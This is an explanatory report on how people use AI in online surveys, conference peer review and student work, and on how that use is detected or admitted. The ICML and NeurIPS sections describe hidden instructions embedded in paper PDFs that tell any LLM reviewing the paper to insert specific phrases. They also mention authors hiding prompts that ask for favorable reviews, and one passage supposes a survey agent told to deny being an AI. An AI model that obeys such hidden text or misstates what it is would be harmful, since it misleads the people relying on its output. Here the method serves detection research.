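Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* (2026) reports that Gordon and colleagues compared online platforms and found very little sign of AI agents completing surveys on nearly all of them. Gordon said Mechanical Turk had a history of "bot problems", and his team concluded that the suspicious answers probably came from old-fashioned scripts rather than chatbots. He was working at Prolific, a competitor of Mechanical Turk, when he co-wrote the 2023 experiment.

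Scripts alone can't explain Xu and Malkin's data, though. When asked which person they would most like to have dinner with, 16 of the 46 suspected LLM users across both platforms named a scientist or technologist, and six of those chose Alan Turing. Only one of the other 153 participants named a scientist or technologist, while many chose relatives or performers. An old script would be unlikely to produce such answers, so an LLM probably wrote many of them, whether a person or a bot submitted them.

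Xu and Malkin tested the pledge only on Prolific, where there was very little AI use to prevent. They didn't try it on Mechanical Turk because they expected the platform's other problems to hide any effect. Someone who runs several accounts for money is unlikely to care about a promise, but the experiment provides no evidence either way.

Xu and Malkin disabled pasting on Mechanical Turk. Suspected LLM use fell from 83.7% to 27.5%, but they used a different method to get the lower figure, which is a minimum, so the two aren't directly comparable. The data got worse in other ways. About 29% of participants gave useless answers, such as "yes" to an open-ended question, or "traffic jam" when asked what companies should do with personal data. Another 14% had no keystroke data, probably because they had switched off the script that blocked pasting. One participant still submitted 72 words about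 having dinner with the mathematician Ada Lovelace. Xu and Malkin recommend allowing pasting and recording it, although they think blocking it might work better on other platforms.

### AI agents and the pledge

In February 2026, the same researchers tested whether the pledge affects AI agents, programs that can operate a web browser and fill in a survey by themselves. They tried agents from Anthropic, Google and Perplexity with three prompts, and ran each combination ten times. Without the pledge, Anthropic's Claude agent completed the survey in 17 of 30 runs and Perplexity's agent in 21. With the pledge, Claude's agent never completed it, and Perplexity's did so in seven runs, each time selecting the option saying it couldn't guarantee that it wouldn't use AI. Google's Gemini agent never completed the survey, with or without the pledge.

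This effect is much clearer than the one on people, and it costs researchers nothing. But it depends entirely on how companies train their agents, and newer versions may behave differently. Xu and Malkin also used only short prompts, so a participant who instructs an agent to accept the pledge and deny being an AI might get a different result.

### Threats of rejection

CloudResearch's *Are Large Language Models a Large Research Problem?* describes an experiment in which three groups answered the same open-ended questions. The researchers gave one group no instruction about AI, asked another not to use it, and warned the third that they would reject the work of anyone who did. The request reduced AI use "somewhat", and the warning reduced it further, to one person in 100.

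The warning plausibly reduced AI use, but the size of the reduction is unknown because CloudResearch gives no figures for the other two groups. AI use could have fallen from 20% to 1% or from 3% to 1%. CloudResearch identified AI users with its own quality-screening product and ZeroGPT, a text detector, and acknowledges that neither is foolproof. It also sells access to the participant panel it tested, and the post uses the result to assure customers that the panel follows the rules. The post is undated but lists Google's Bard among the leading chatbots, which places it around 2023.

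A threat also needs to be believable, and there is little reason to believe this one on Prolific. Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues compared workers' ChatGPT histories with their records of completed Prolific studies (*AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated*, 2026). They confirmed 61 cases in which a worker used ChatGPT on a study that explicitly prohibited AI. The ban was visible in the chat itself, so it had been on these workers' screens, though someone who pasted in a whole page of instructions may not have read it. Researchers had reached a decision on 60 of the 61 submissions, and they approved and paid for all 60.

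Most of those researchers presumably never noticed. Prolific also tells researchers that they can't reject a participant solely because its recommended study-design techniques turned up signs of AI use. That protects innocent workers from false accusations, but it also gives experienced workers little reason to fear a warning. In the plagiarism study described earlier, students responded strongly only after they learned they had been caught.

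### How much AI use there is to prevent

The effect of a request also depends on how many people would otherwise use AI. Sehgal and colleagues provide the best evidence on this, because they observed chats directly instead of relying on detectors or self-reports. Their data cover 712,930 submissions between December 2022 and February 2026 by 408 workers who used ChatGPT at least weekly. ChatGPT contributed to an answer in 7,100 submissions, or 1.0% (95% interval 0.7% to 1.3%), with no clear trend over the period.

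That is far below the 27.6% in the 2023 experiment and the 8% in the drone survey, but the figures don't really conflict. The 2023 task was unusually tempting to hand to an LLM, whereas many Prolific studies ask for few or no written answers. About 57% of the submissions with AI help, or roughly 4,100, involved free-form answers. If one in ten of all the submissions asked for such answers (an invented share), nearly 6% of those would have had AI help, which is close to the rate in the drone survey.

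The 1% may also be somewhat too low, because about three-quarters of the workers regularly used other AI services, whose histories the researchers didn't collect. But people who use ChatGPT every week probably use it in studies more than the average Prolific worker does. An LLM sorted the chats, and its labels matched a human reader's on 88 of 100 submissions.

AI use was also concentrated among a few people. Although 68% of the workers had used ChatGPT on a study at least once, 21 of the 408 accounted for 64% of the submissions with AI help. Without those 21, the rate would have been 0.4%. Requests and pledges may work very differently on occasional and heavy users. A clear rule might easily deter a worker who has used ChatGPT in two studies out of a thousand. A worker who has used it in hundreds, and always gets paid, has probably read many such rules already. If requests mainly influence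 occasional users, they could change the behavior of most people who ever use AI and still leave most of the AI-written answers in the data.

Sehgal and colleagues can't test whether participants avoid AI when asked, because they usually didn't know whether a study had banned it. The 61 confirmed cases are only those where the ban appeared in the chat, so they don't show how often workers break such rules.

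### Trials without results

A much larger experiment is under way. Kuruvila, Naidu and Song (2026), in *Measuring Economic Determinants of AI Use in Online Data Markets*, registered a trial with about 3,000 Prolific participants and smaller samples from other platforms. Participants will answer questions about probability and their own beliefs, write summaries and label data. The trial varies four things independently:

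- base pay, which is high or low
- a bonus for good performance, which is absent, low or high
- tools that discourage AI use, which are present or absent
- sanctions, which are either absent or consist of a moral appeal and a fine for using AI

This makes 24 combinations of about 125 people each. The sample is large enough because the researchers can compare all of the roughly 1,500 people who faced sanctions with the roughly 1,500 who didn't. If 8% of people use AI when there are no sanctions, this comparison would probably detect a fall to about 5.5% with sanctions. The trial could also show whether better pay makes people more willing to do the work themselves, which neither earlier experiment tested.

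The trial combines the moral appeal with a fine, so it can't show whether an appeal works without a penalty. The researchers also plan to combine keystrokes, text detection and self-reports into overall measures of AI use. If sanctions make people less willing to admit using AI, as the direct request seems to have done in 2023, a combined measure could fall even if just as many people use AI. Reporting results separately for each type of evidence would avoid this problem.

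The trial is due to end on December 31, 2026, and its registry entry, last updated in May, contains no results. Buschmann's trial of the quotation-mark signal has ended but has no reported results either. Other experiments from 2026 on honesty messages are less relevant. For example, Mukherjee, Rohles and colleagues (2026) found in *Can Theory-Informed Message Framing Drive Honest and Motivated Performance* that short motivational messages cut the share of people who cheated on every item of an anagram test from 33% to 19%. However, they didn't ask anyone to avoid AI or make a promise.

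## What happened when ICML checked reviewers who had agreed not to use AI?

In March 2026 the machine learning conference ICML rejected 497 papers because their authors included reviewers who had used an LLM after agreeing not to. The organizers had hidden instructions in the papers under review that directed LLMs to use certain phrases, and 795 reviews contained those phrases. These reviews were almost certainly written with the help of an LLM. But they made up only about 1.5% of the reviews written under the ban, and other evidence suggests that the real violation rate was many times higher.

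### Two policies and a choice

ICML banned reviewers from using LLMs in 2025. Before setting the 2026 policy, the chairs surveyed past reviewers, as Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues (2025) explain in *Introducing ICML 2026 policy for LLMs in reviews*. They asked 500 people about a complete ban, and only 74 replied. About 40% of these strongly preferred the ban and about 30% strongly preferred a policy that allowed LLMs. Any single rule would have alienated many volunteers, so the chairs adopted two. Policy A forbade LLMs at every stage, while Policy B let reviewers use one to understand a paper, find related work and polish their own text.

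Authors could require Policy A for their paper, and did so for 29% of main-track papers. Those who required it and also reviewed had to be willing to follow Policy A themselves. Reviewers also stated a preference. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Kim, Deng and colleagues, 2026) reports the numbers, and the split in the third row follows from its totals.

| Reviewer's preference | Reviewers | Policy they had to follow |
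|---|---|---|
| Policy A | 2,726 | A |
| Policy B | 5,711 | B |
| Either | 8,387 | A for about 7,500, B for about 900 |
| Not asked, because they joined late | 486 | A |

ICML had warned that reviewers who preferred Policy B might still have to follow Policy A, but so many reviewers accepted either policy that this never became necessary. Everyone who broke Policy A's ban on AI had therefore either accepted it or joined late, when it was the only option.

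Many reviewers who accepted Policy A hadn't asked for it. About 70% of the main-track reviewers under the policy had said only that they didn't mind which one they got. Some others may have had no real choice, because a co-author had insisted on Policy A for a joint paper. Forgetting the rule was still a poor excuse, since the reviewing website displayed each reviewer's policy and repeated it on every paper.

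### How the test worked

Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues describe the test in *On Violations of LLM Review Policies*, the post that announced the rejections. It had four steps:

1. The organizers compiled a dictionary of 170,000 phrases.
2. For each paper, they drew two phrases at random and added an instruction to the PDF, invisible to a human reader, telling any LLM to include both in the review.
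3. They searched the submitted reviews for the two phrases belonging to each paper.
4. A person checked every flagged review for an innocent explanation, such as a reviewer who had found the hidden instruction and was reporting it.

The organizers didn't use a detector such as Pangram, so reviewers whose prose merely resembled an LLM's were in no extra danger.

The method comes from Rao, Kumar and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting LLM-Generated Peer Reviews*. They hid instructions in white text at the end of papers submitted to another conference, ICLR, and asked models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic to review them. They tried three kinds of phrase, and also searched for them in 10,022 reviews from 2021, before ChatGPT existed:

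| Kind of phrase | Possible phrases | LLM reviews that included the phrase | Phrases that survived paraphrasing by another LLM | Reviews from 2021 with any of the possible phrases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed opening, such as "This paper explores the key aspect" | 1,200 | 80% to 96% | 0% | 1.2% |
| Rare technical term | 1,000 | 45% to 95% | 81% to 95% | 99.8% |
| Invented citation, such as "Baker et al. (2008)" | 109,989 | 95% to 100% | 94% to 100% | 2.6% |

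The technical terms weren't rare enough, as the average review from 2021 contained between four and five of them. If a conference had drawn one term per paper and flagged every match, it would have wrongly accused about 0.4% of those reviewers, or 40 people. Rao and colleagues could remove the false flags by discarding ambiguous cases, but with only 1,000 terms the test then caught almost no LLM reviews. The test still caught at least 92% of LLM reviews when it used the invented citations.

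ICML raised the number of possible combinations from 170,000 to about 14.4 billion (170,000 × 169,999 / 2) by requiring two phrases together.

### The 0.0001 chance of a wrong flag

A reviewer who writes unaided might happen to use eight phrases from the dictionary. Those phrases make 28 pairs, so the chance that they include the pair drawn for that paper is 28 in 14.4 billion, or about one in 500 million. If ICML had drawn only one phrase per paper, the chance would have been 8 in 170,000, which would have produced two or three false accusations over the roughly 53,000 reviews written under Policy A.

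Rao and colleagues prove a general limit on the chance of making even one false accusation, which statisticians call the family-wise error rate. Applied to pairs, it is:

$$P(\text{at least one false flag}) \le \sum_{i=1}^{R}\frac{n_i}{N}$$

Here R is the number of reviews, nᵢ is the number of dictionary pairs in review i, and N is the number of possible pairs. If each of 53,000 reviews contains eight dictionary phrases, which form 28 pairs, the sum is about 1.5 million divided by 14.4 billion, or 0.0001. That is the figure ICML reported, but the eight phrases per review are an invented number chosen to reproduce it.

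A chance of 0.0001 means that if ICML ran the whole conference 10,000 times with honest reviewers, it would expect to wrongly accuse at least one reviewer in about one of those runs. This is much stricter than a false positive rate of 0.0001 per text, which is roughly what Pangram claims. A detector with that rate would wrongly flag about five of 53,000 human reviews. ICML's limit holds for any writing style because the organizers draw the phrases at random, independently of the reviewer's habits.

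The calculation covers only the chance that a reviewer wrote both phrases by coincidence. Someone who saw the hidden instruction and quoted it would also produce both phrases without using an LLM, so ICML needed the human check. Agarwal and colleagues say they judged only whether reviewers had broken the rule, not the quality of the reviews or the reviewers' intentions.

### The penalties

ICML deleted all 795 flagged reviews, which came from 506 reviewers. It also removed 51 of these reviewers from the pool and deleted their remaining reviews, because more than half of each person's reviews had been flagged.

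Reciprocal reviewers, the authors whom each submission had to nominate to review other papers, received the harshest penalty. They made up 398 of the 506 reviewers, and ICML rejected their 497 submissions, about 2% of all the papers it had received. The other 108 weren't reciprocal reviewers for any active submission. Some reviewers wrote to the organizers to admit what they had done, which is further evidence that the flags were right.

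ICML's *Peer-review Ethics* allows the conference to reject all of a negligent reviewer's papers regardless of merit. Co-authors therefore lost those submissions too, even if they had never used an LLM to review. ICML accepted about 27% of submissions, so if the 497 rejected papers were typical, it would otherwise have accepted around 130 of them.

Only a tenth of the flagged reviewers had flags on more than half of their reviews. Reviewers under Policy A wrote about five reviews each. If the hidden instruction worked 80% of the time, a reviewer who pasted all five papers into a chatbot would have had a 94% chance of at least three flagged reviews. Most of the other flagged reviewers therefore probably used an LLM this carelessly on only one or two papers, or edited the phrases out of their other reviews.

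### Why 1% is not the violation rate

ICML announced that it had found violations in about 1% of all reviews, but that total includes reviews by people under Policy B, to whom the ban did not apply. Kim and colleagues count roughly 53,000 reviews under Policy A, and about 1.5% of those were flagged. The 506 flagged reviewers were nearly 5% of the reviewers under the ban.

Both figures are lower bounds, partly because models sometimes ignored the instruction. In the organizers' trials shortly before the submission deadline, most models followed it more than 80% of the time. Correcting for an 80% success rate would raise 1.5% only to about 1.9%, so this explains little of the gap. A bigger problem is that the test was public knowledge for almost the entire review period, so reviewers who had heard of it could delete the phrases or remove the instruction from the PDF.

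The test also catches only reviewers who give an LLM the PDF and paste its answer into the review. If a reviewer asked a chatbot for the paper's weaknesses and wrote them up by hand, or gave it only a finished draft of the review to polish, the review would not contain the phrases the test looks for. These milder uses are probably the most common. In an anonymous survey after the conference, 74% of the reviewers who had used an LLM said they had used it to edit their own text, and 67% to understand the paper.

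Two other measures gave much higher rates:

| Measure | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|
| Reviews with both hidden phrases | 1.5% | 2.9% |
| Reviewers who reported using an LLM | 22.5% | 91.5% |
| Reviews that Pangram labeled "AI" or "mixed" | 47.8% | 63.0% |

The 22.5% is 165 of the 732 survey respondents who said they had been under the ban. It is probably too low, because only about 7% of reviewers responded, award-winning reviewers were overrepresented, and the organizers excluded everyone they had already caught.

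The Pangram figure comes from a sample of reviews, weighted to represent all papers under each policy. It may overstate the violation rate, because Policy A tolerated inadvertent LLM use through an ordinary grammar checker. Based on Saha and colleagues' Grammarly test, such use would account for only about 11 of the 48 points, even if every reviewer had accepted all the suggestions. Pangram flags unaided reviews too rarely to explain the rest. Agarwal and colleagues consider the numbers hard to interpret, but together the two measures make it likely that at least a fifth of reviewers broke the ban.

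### Whether the ban changed anything

A randomized experiment within the conference shows that the ban had some effect. Kim and colleagues took reviewers who had accepted either policy and whose assigned papers all allowed Policy B. They randomly assigned 1,008 to Policy A, the ban, and 912 to Policy B, then ran 500 reviews from each group through Pangram. It labeled 51.8% of the reviews under the ban "AI" or "mixed", compared with 64.6% of the others, a difference of about 13 points (95% interval roughly 7 to 19).

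The ban therefore cut detectable AI use by about a fifth, similar to the effect of the direct request in the 2023 experiment with medical abstracts. The true reduction may be larger, because Pangram misses much of the polishing that Policy B allowed. But the ICML experiment compares a ban with explicit permission, so it doesn't show how a ban compares with giving reviewers no instructions. It also can't separate the effect of agreeing to the rule from the effect of fearing the loss of a paper.

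### The dispute at NeurIPS

NeurIPS used a similar test on reviewers for its 2026 conference, and The Transmitter's *Scientists decry conference’s use of hidden prompts to snare AI peer reviews* (2026) reports open opposition to it. NeurIPS forbids reviewers to upload papers to chatbots, because this breaches confidentiality, but allows them to use chatbots for background research.

Sören Auer, a computer scientist at Leibniz University Hannover, called the test "a trap that presumes bad faith" and argued that it damages the trust that reviewing depends on. Sara Atito of the University of Surrey said that reviewers get too much of the blame for peer review's problems and that the test would not solve them.

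Auer also complained that the hidden text had misled him. He saw it after converting the PDF into a Word document, as he sometimes does, and rejected the paper because he concluded that its authors were trying to manipulate an LLM. He reversed his decision only after finding hidden text in a second paper and reading a Reddit discussion. His suspicion was reasonable, since researchers have been caught hiding instructions that ask for favorable reviews. ICML treats such instructions as grounds for rejecting every paper by the authors involved, including those who didn't know about them.

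The NeurIPS organizers said they were replying to every reviewer who noticed the instructions and asking them not to penalize the papers. But a reviewer who lowers a score without contacting the organizers won't get that request.

Nihar Shah, who co-wrote the paper by Rao and colleagues and led the test at ICML, defended the approach as "viable and feasible". He said researchers had shown "overwhelming support" for it because they were tired of colleagues pasting in AI reviews without any effort. Shah has a stake in the method and had shared it with NeurIPS. Responses to the ICML survey were more mixed. Several respondents praised the test but called it "already obsolete" because both reviewers and newer models could get around it.

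The charge of bad faith is weaker against ICML, which let most reviewers choose their rule first, than against NeurIPS, which imposed one rule on everyone. Either conference could probably avoid the harm to authors by telling all reviewers in advance that papers may contain hidden text added by the conference. This would also warn cheats, but the ICML test caught 506 people even though it was public almost the whole time.

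It is also unclear whether NeurIPS can match ICML's accuracy. The Transmitter gives "The claims of the paper" as an example of a telltale phrase, and a person could easily write that. Atito found the same instruction in all four papers she reviewed. If every paper carried the same stock phrases, they were not drawn at random, and the proof by Rao and colleagues would not apply. The NeurIPS organizers declined to discuss the details, saying that doing so would make the test less effective.

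### ICML's rule for 2027

ICML has since dropped the ban. In *How reviewers used LLMs at ICML 2026*, Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues (2026) announced in December that Policy B, which allows some LLM use, will apply to every paper at the 2027 conference. Most survey respondents, including those who hadn't used an LLM, supported allowing help with tasks such as polishing. The ban had also made little difference to acceptance rates. ICML accepted 27.0% of the 1,686 papers it had randomly moved from Policy B to Policy A, which banned LLMs, and 26.5% of those that stayed under Policy B.

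The chairs now suggest that norms, concrete examples and better incentives may work better than rules that are hard to enforce. Reviewers who admitted inappropriate use often blamed their workload or said they didn't know what was allowed. Clearer guidance might help those who were unsure of the rules, but it would do little for those who were overworked.

The change also makes the hidden-instruction test much weaker evidence of a violation. Policy B lets reviewers upload a paper to an LLM and later have one polish their review. If they do both in the same chat, the LLM might add the hidden phrases to a review that follows the rules. ICML took no action over the 2.9% of Policy B reviews that contained the hidden phrases in 2026. Reviewers did not find the looser rule easier to follow either, since 36.5% of survey respondents under Policy B admitted using an LLM in at least one way it explicitly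 forbade.

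## Do people admit AI use when asked?

Some people admit AI use when asked, but direct questions probably miss a lot of it, especially when an admission could harm the person. In a 2023 study of Vietnamese students, the estimated rate of ChatGPT cheating was about two and a half times as high when the survey method hid individual answers as when students were asked directly. Researchers seem to disclose AI use in their papers even less, although most of the evidence comes from comparing their statements with a detector's flags.

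### What students say about themselves and their peers

Ling, Kale and Imas (2026), in *Underreporting of AI Use*, anonymously surveyed 338 University of Chicago undergraduates. About 60% said they used AI themselves, and about 90% said their peers did. The students most often put their own use at zero to one day a week, while the median answer for peers was four to five days (Imas, *Why Students Lie About Using AI*, Chicago Booth Review, 2025).

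One form of indirect questioning is to ask people about others to learn about the people answering. Someone who feels bad about using AI may deny it, but has no reason to feel bad about saying that friends use it. According to the University of Chicago's account of the study, asking people about their own use and about their peers' use should give about the same number, because every respondent is also somebody's peer.

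Ling and colleagues think the gap comes from embarrassment. They showed the two figures to a separate group of 98 undergraduates and asked why the figures differed. Most of the explanations were that students didn't want to admit using AI. According to The Hechinger Report, respondents said an admission would make a student look "lazy" or unable to do the coursework alone, and one thought students feared expulsion. Imas concluded that the true figure is closer to 90% than to 60%, but acknowledged that the researchers had no record of what students actually did.

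The second survey is weak evidence, because those 98 students could only guess at other people's motives. The wording of the peer question may also explain part of the gap. The Hechinger Report says that 90% of students believed "the average student" on campus used AI. If 60% of students use AI, the average student uses it, and everyone who answers correctly will say so. The answers about days per week don't have this problem and still show a large gap.

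Students may also overestimate how much their peers use AI. The Hechinger Report points out that they often overestimate heavy drinking, drug use and casual sex, because people who do these things are more noticeable than those who don't. ChatGPT is also easy to notice on a classmate's laptop. One reason Imas gives for believing the 90% figure is that he sees ChatGPT on students' laptops while teaching, but he admits he has no idea what they are using it for.

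Other surveys have found gaps of very different sizes:

| Survey | Question | Own use | Estimate for peers |
|---|---|---|---|
| University of Chicago | Any use of AI | 60% | 90% |
| Middlebury College | Occasional use (self), regular use for schoolwork (peers) | 62.0% | 64.5% |
| Dartmouth College | Explaining difficult concepts | 66.4% | 72.3% |
| Dartmouth College | Drafting essays | 17.0% | 63.4% |
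| Programming course that allowed LLMs | Frequency, from 1 to 5 | 3.5 | 4.3 |

The Middlebury and Dartmouth figures come from *Generative AI in Higher Education* (2025), which studied Middlebury students and cites the Dartmouth survey. The small gap at Middlebury would probably have been larger if both questions had asked about the same frequency of use, since fewer students use AI regularly than occasionally.

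Dartmouth students' estimates of their peers' AI use are close to what they report about themselves for a respectable use, but much higher for a dubious one. Their estimate of how many students have AI draft their essays is nearly four times the share who say they do it themselves. If that estimate is right, almost three-quarters of the students who do this don't admit it, but the self-reports may be right and the estimate too high. Embarrassment would produce this pattern, but so would a habit of expecting the worst of other people, and the Dartmouth figures aren't enough to tell which explanation is correct.

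The programming course somewhat supports the second explanation. *Insights from Social Shaping Theory* (2024) describes a class in which students could use LLMs to explain or debug code, provided they cited the tools. In an anonymous survey, students still rated their classmates' use well above their own, even though most kinds of use broke no rule. In interviews, most students assumed that unauthorized use was widespread in their other courses because nobody enforced the rules there.

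In *Are they just delegating?*, Albers, Strauß and colleagues (2026) asked 236 German university teachers and students to guess the other group's AI use, with a bonus for matching what that group reported. Both groups guessed higher than the reports. The bonus rewarded matching the reports, so a teacher who thought students underreported their use should have guessed below their own estimate of actual use. The high guesses suggest that people expect more AI use than others will admit to, although some participants may not have thought the bonus through. The study can't show whether the guesses or the reports were closer to the truth.

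Both explanations are probably partly right, so students likely underreport their own use on average and overestimate their peers' use. The 30-point gap in Chicago therefore doesn't measure how many students lied.

### Hiding the answer in a count

A list experiment lets people admit something without anyone knowing that they did. Researchers randomly split participants into two groups and give both the same list of statements, except that one group's list has an extra statement about the sensitive behavior. Participants report only how many statements are true of them, not which ones.

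Suppose 100 students read four harmless statements, such as "I plan to take a summer course", and report 180 true statements between them, an average of 1.80. Another 100 read the same four statements plus "I have cheated with ChatGPT", and report 205, an average of 2.05. Because chance decided who got which list, the two groups should be about equally likely to agree with the harmless statements. The extra 25 must then come from the added one, so about 25% of the students have cheated:

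$$\text{prevalence} = \text{average count with the extra statement} - \text{average count without it}$$

A student who answers "2" does not reveal which two statements are true, but one who answers "5" admits that all five are. Researchers therefore include one harmless statement that almost everyone will reject and another that almost everyone will accept, so that few people answer at either extreme.

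Nguyen and Goto (2024), in *Unmasking academic cheating behavior in the artificial intelligence era*, used this method on 1,386 undergraduates at Thai Nguyen University in Vietnam in May 2023. The four harmless statements were about serving on a class management board, getting a top mark, taking a summer course and planning a master's degree. One group saw only these four. A second group also saw a statement about having cheated in assignments or tests with ChatGPT, while a third saw the four plus a statement about intending to do so. The researchers then asked the first group directly whether they had cheated with ChatGPT and whether they intended to.

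| | Average without the extra statement | Average with it | List estimate | Direct question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Has cheated with ChatGPT | 1.821 | 2.058 | 23.7% | 9.6% |
| Intends to cheat with ChatGPT | 1.820 | 2.036 | 21.6% | 22.5% |

Nguyen and Goto estimate that 23.7% of students had cheated in the past, but only 9.6% admitted it when asked directly. This implies that more than half of the students who had cheated denied it. Nguyen and Goto describe their estimate as almost three times the direct figure, though it is closer to two and a half times.

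That conclusion is uncertain because list experiments are very imprecise. The counts vary mainly with the harmless statements, which makes the effect of the AI statement hard to detect. The list estimate had a standard error of 6.8 percentage points, about five times that of the direct question, so its 95% interval runs from roughly 10% to 37%. The 14-point gap between the two methods could be anything from almost zero to 28 points.

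The results for smaller groups are even less reliable. Nguyen and Goto estimate that about 33% of women in their later years of study had cheated, 43 points more than the rate for women in their first two years. This implies a rate of about −10% for the women in their first two years, which is impossible and can only be noise.

Students in the study admitted planning to cheat about as often when asked directly as they did in the list, but they hid past cheating when asked directly. Planning to cheat isn't punishable, whereas the university fails students who cheat in a subject and can expel repeat offenders. Their schools had also sent them the survey through an internal system, which can't have made a direct confession feel safe. Shame apparently didn't stop students from admitting that they planned to cheat, which suggests that fear of punishment kept many from admitting that they had.

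A list experiment protects people from being identified, but a student who pasted in ChatGPT's answer and doesn't think of that as cheating will still leave the statement out of the count. Imas makes a related point that techniques that hide answers behind a random device work well when people fear others' reactions, but less well when they don't want to admit something to themselves.

In *Student (Mis)Use of Generative AI Tools for University-Related Tasks*, Reiter, Jörling and colleagues surveyed 498 students at a large European university using a method designed to reduce false denials. *Generative AI in Higher Education* reports their estimate that 16% had used AI in an exam or assignment without indicating it, while 69% had used it for some university task. Even with a method that makes it safer to admit AI use, most students who used AI apparently hadn't used it secretly in graded work.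 The same discussion cites a study in which the share of high school students who reported cheating changed little after ChatGPT's release. That result is harder to interpret, because those students may not see the newer forms of cheating as cheating.

### Participants in online studies

Zhang, Xu and Alvero (2025), in *Generative AI Meets Open-Ended Survey Responses*, asked people on Prolific whether they used LLMs to help answer open-ended survey questions, and promised no penalty for the answer. About 34% said yes. Admission was much rarer in the experiments where researchers had just asked participants not to use AI. In the 2023 study of medical abstracts, 3% admitted it after the direct request, and in the drone survey nobody on Prolific did.

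Much of the difference probably comes from what each study asked. Zhang, Xu and Alvero seem to have asked about participants' habits, while the other two studies asked about the task that people had just finished. Like the Vietnamese students' plans to cheat, sometimes using ChatGPT in surveys is fairly safe to admit, because the admission doesn't identify a particular breach and no researcher can reject a submission over it.

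The 34% is also a share of people, not answers. In the chat histories that Sehgal and colleagues examined, most workers had used ChatGPT on a study at least once, but it had contributed to only 1% of submissions. So if a third of participants use LLMs, it doesn't follow that a third of the answers in a new data set come from one.

Some people don't admit to using AI even when they are promised they won't be punished for it. The 2023 study of medical abstracts made a similar promise, yet most of the people who had almost certainly used ChatGPT didn't admit it. The promise removes the financial risk, but participants may not believe the promise, or may not want to tell a researcher that they ignored the instructions.

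### What authors must disclose, and how many do

Most publishers let authors use LLMs but require them to disclose it. Zhang and colleagues note that the Association for Computing Machinery and Elsevier both permit text created with generative AI and require full disclosure. Unlike participants who have agreed to avoid AI, these authors can use it and still follow the rule by saying so, but they may break the rule if they stay silent.

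For its 2026 conference, ICLR required authors and reviewers to disclose any use of an LLM and take responsibility for what it produced. It said it would reject, without review, any paper with extensive undisclosed LLM use. Reviewers who posted very poor reviews with false claims or invented references could have their own submissions rejected.

ICLR enforced its disclosure rule narrowly. It used detection tools only to pick out papers for the area chairs, the senior researchers who oversee reviewing, to examine. Because detectors make mistakes, the conference promised to act only if a chair found concrete evidence, such as false claims or invented references. A paper half-written by an LLM without disclosure will probably be rejected if it cites articles that don't exist, but the chairs have nothing to act on if the author has removed such errors. In practice, the penalty falls mainly on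 careless authors. This still protects readers from the worst papers, but it gives careful authors little reason to disclose.

*Nature* reported in September 2025 that the American Association for Cancer Research, which publishes ten journals, had screened its submissions with Pangram and found probable LLM text in 23% of the abstracts submitted in 2024. The association required authors to disclose AI use when they submitted, but fewer than a quarter of those who appeared to have used it had done so.

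Disclosures in published papers are much rarer. He and Bu (2025), in *Academic journals' AI policies fail to curb the surge in AI-assisted academic writing*, found that about 70% of the 5,114 journals they examined had an AI policy, usually one requiring disclosure. They searched the full text of roughly 75,000 papers published since 2023 and found that only 76 (0.1%) disclosed AI use. If LLMs were used in just 5% of those papers (a deliberately low guess, since they were used in at least 13.5% of biomedical abstracts in 2024), about 3,750 papers should have included a disclosure, and the 76 that did are 2% of that number.

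The gap between "fewer than a quarter" and 2% probably reflects how journals ask. A submission form can require every author to answer, while a statement in the paper usually depends on the author remembering the rule and volunteering the information. Some authors may also have disclosed their AI use on a form without the disclosure appearing in the published article.

Neither comparison shows how many authors lied. Some may have used an LLM only to reword their flagged abstracts, which some publishers don't ask authors to report and some authors may not count as AI use. But Pangram misses much light editing, so more authors may be in the group that should have disclosed something than it flags.

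The closest comparison from 2026 is ICML's survey of reviewers. Those under the ban admitted using an LLM at nearly half the rate at which Pangram flagged their reviews. People who had broken an explicit rule were therefore more forthcoming in an anonymous survey after the conference than the cancer researchers were on a form attached to their names.

### Why people hide it

To study why people keep LLM use secret, Zhang and colleagues first surveyed 180 LLM users, of whom 112 (62%) said they had used an LLM in secret at least once. They then asked 300 people, in six groups of 50, to imagine they had used a chatbot. Participants rated whether they would keep quiet about it, and whether they would hide it even if someone asked.

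| Task | Would not mention it | Would hide it if asked |
|---|---|---|
| General information search | 40% | 16% |
| School work | 62% | 50% |
| Creative writing | 66% | 52% |
| Work tasks | 68% | 46% |
| Academic writing | 70% | 50% |
| Personal messages | 92% | 70% |

If people behave as they predict, asking directly would raise the share who are open about using AI in academic writing from about 30% to 50%. That would help explain why forms get more disclosures than voluntary statements but still miss so many users. With 50 people per task, each percentage could be off by about 14 points. The data are from the winter of 2023–24, and attitudes may have changed since.

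The type of task affected whether people hid their AI use when asked, mainly because they expected others to judge them. For school work, only 10% of participants thought using the chatbot was immoral, but 70% believed other people would see it as unethical or inappropriate. In the researchers' statistical model, this expected judgment accounted for 89% of the task's effect. People's own judgments had no significant effect, nor did their age, gender, self-esteem or concern about privacy.

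The real cases from the first survey are less one-sided. The most common reason, in 26 of the 77 relevant cases, was people's own moral doubt about using an LLM. One participant who had written with ChatGPT's help said it felt like cheating. The experiment may have missed this because its participants hadn't done anything to feel guilty about. Zhang and colleagues also acknowledge that their model fit the data poorly on one measure.

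Confusion about the rules is another reason people do not disclose AI use. At Middlebury, which leaves AI policy to departments and individual teachers, 79% of students said they understood when they could use AI in class, but only 31% said they knew how to cite it properly. Imas describes similarly mixed policies at Chicago, where some teachers want students to use AI and others threaten harsh consequences. A student who takes both kinds of class can't be sure that teachers will treat disclosure as honesty. Some Middlebury students also complained that bans give those who secretly use AI an advantage over those who obey the rules.

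### Whether honesty is punished

Zhang and colleagues couldn't tell whether people were right to expect harsh judgments. Niszczota and Grützner (2026) tested this with money in *Antisocial behavior towards large language model users*. In the first phase, participants counted emojis in five pictures and could earn a £1 bonus. Some could press a button to see an LLM's answer, which was always correct. The next group learned either how often each person had pressed the button or only how often the person claimed to have pressed it.

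These 491 judges, a representative sample of British adults, each had 40p. They could keep it or spend some of it to destroy part of a worker's bonus, at a rate of 5p destroyed for each penny spent. They gained nothing by doing so. The table shows the average share of the bonus they destroyed:

| Pictures on which the worker used the LLM | Use the judge could see | Use the worker reported |
|---|---|---|
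| 0 | 9.7% | 11.5% |
| 1 | 13.7% | 14.9% |
| 3 | 24.6% | 23.8% |
| 5 | 35.8% | 32.3% |

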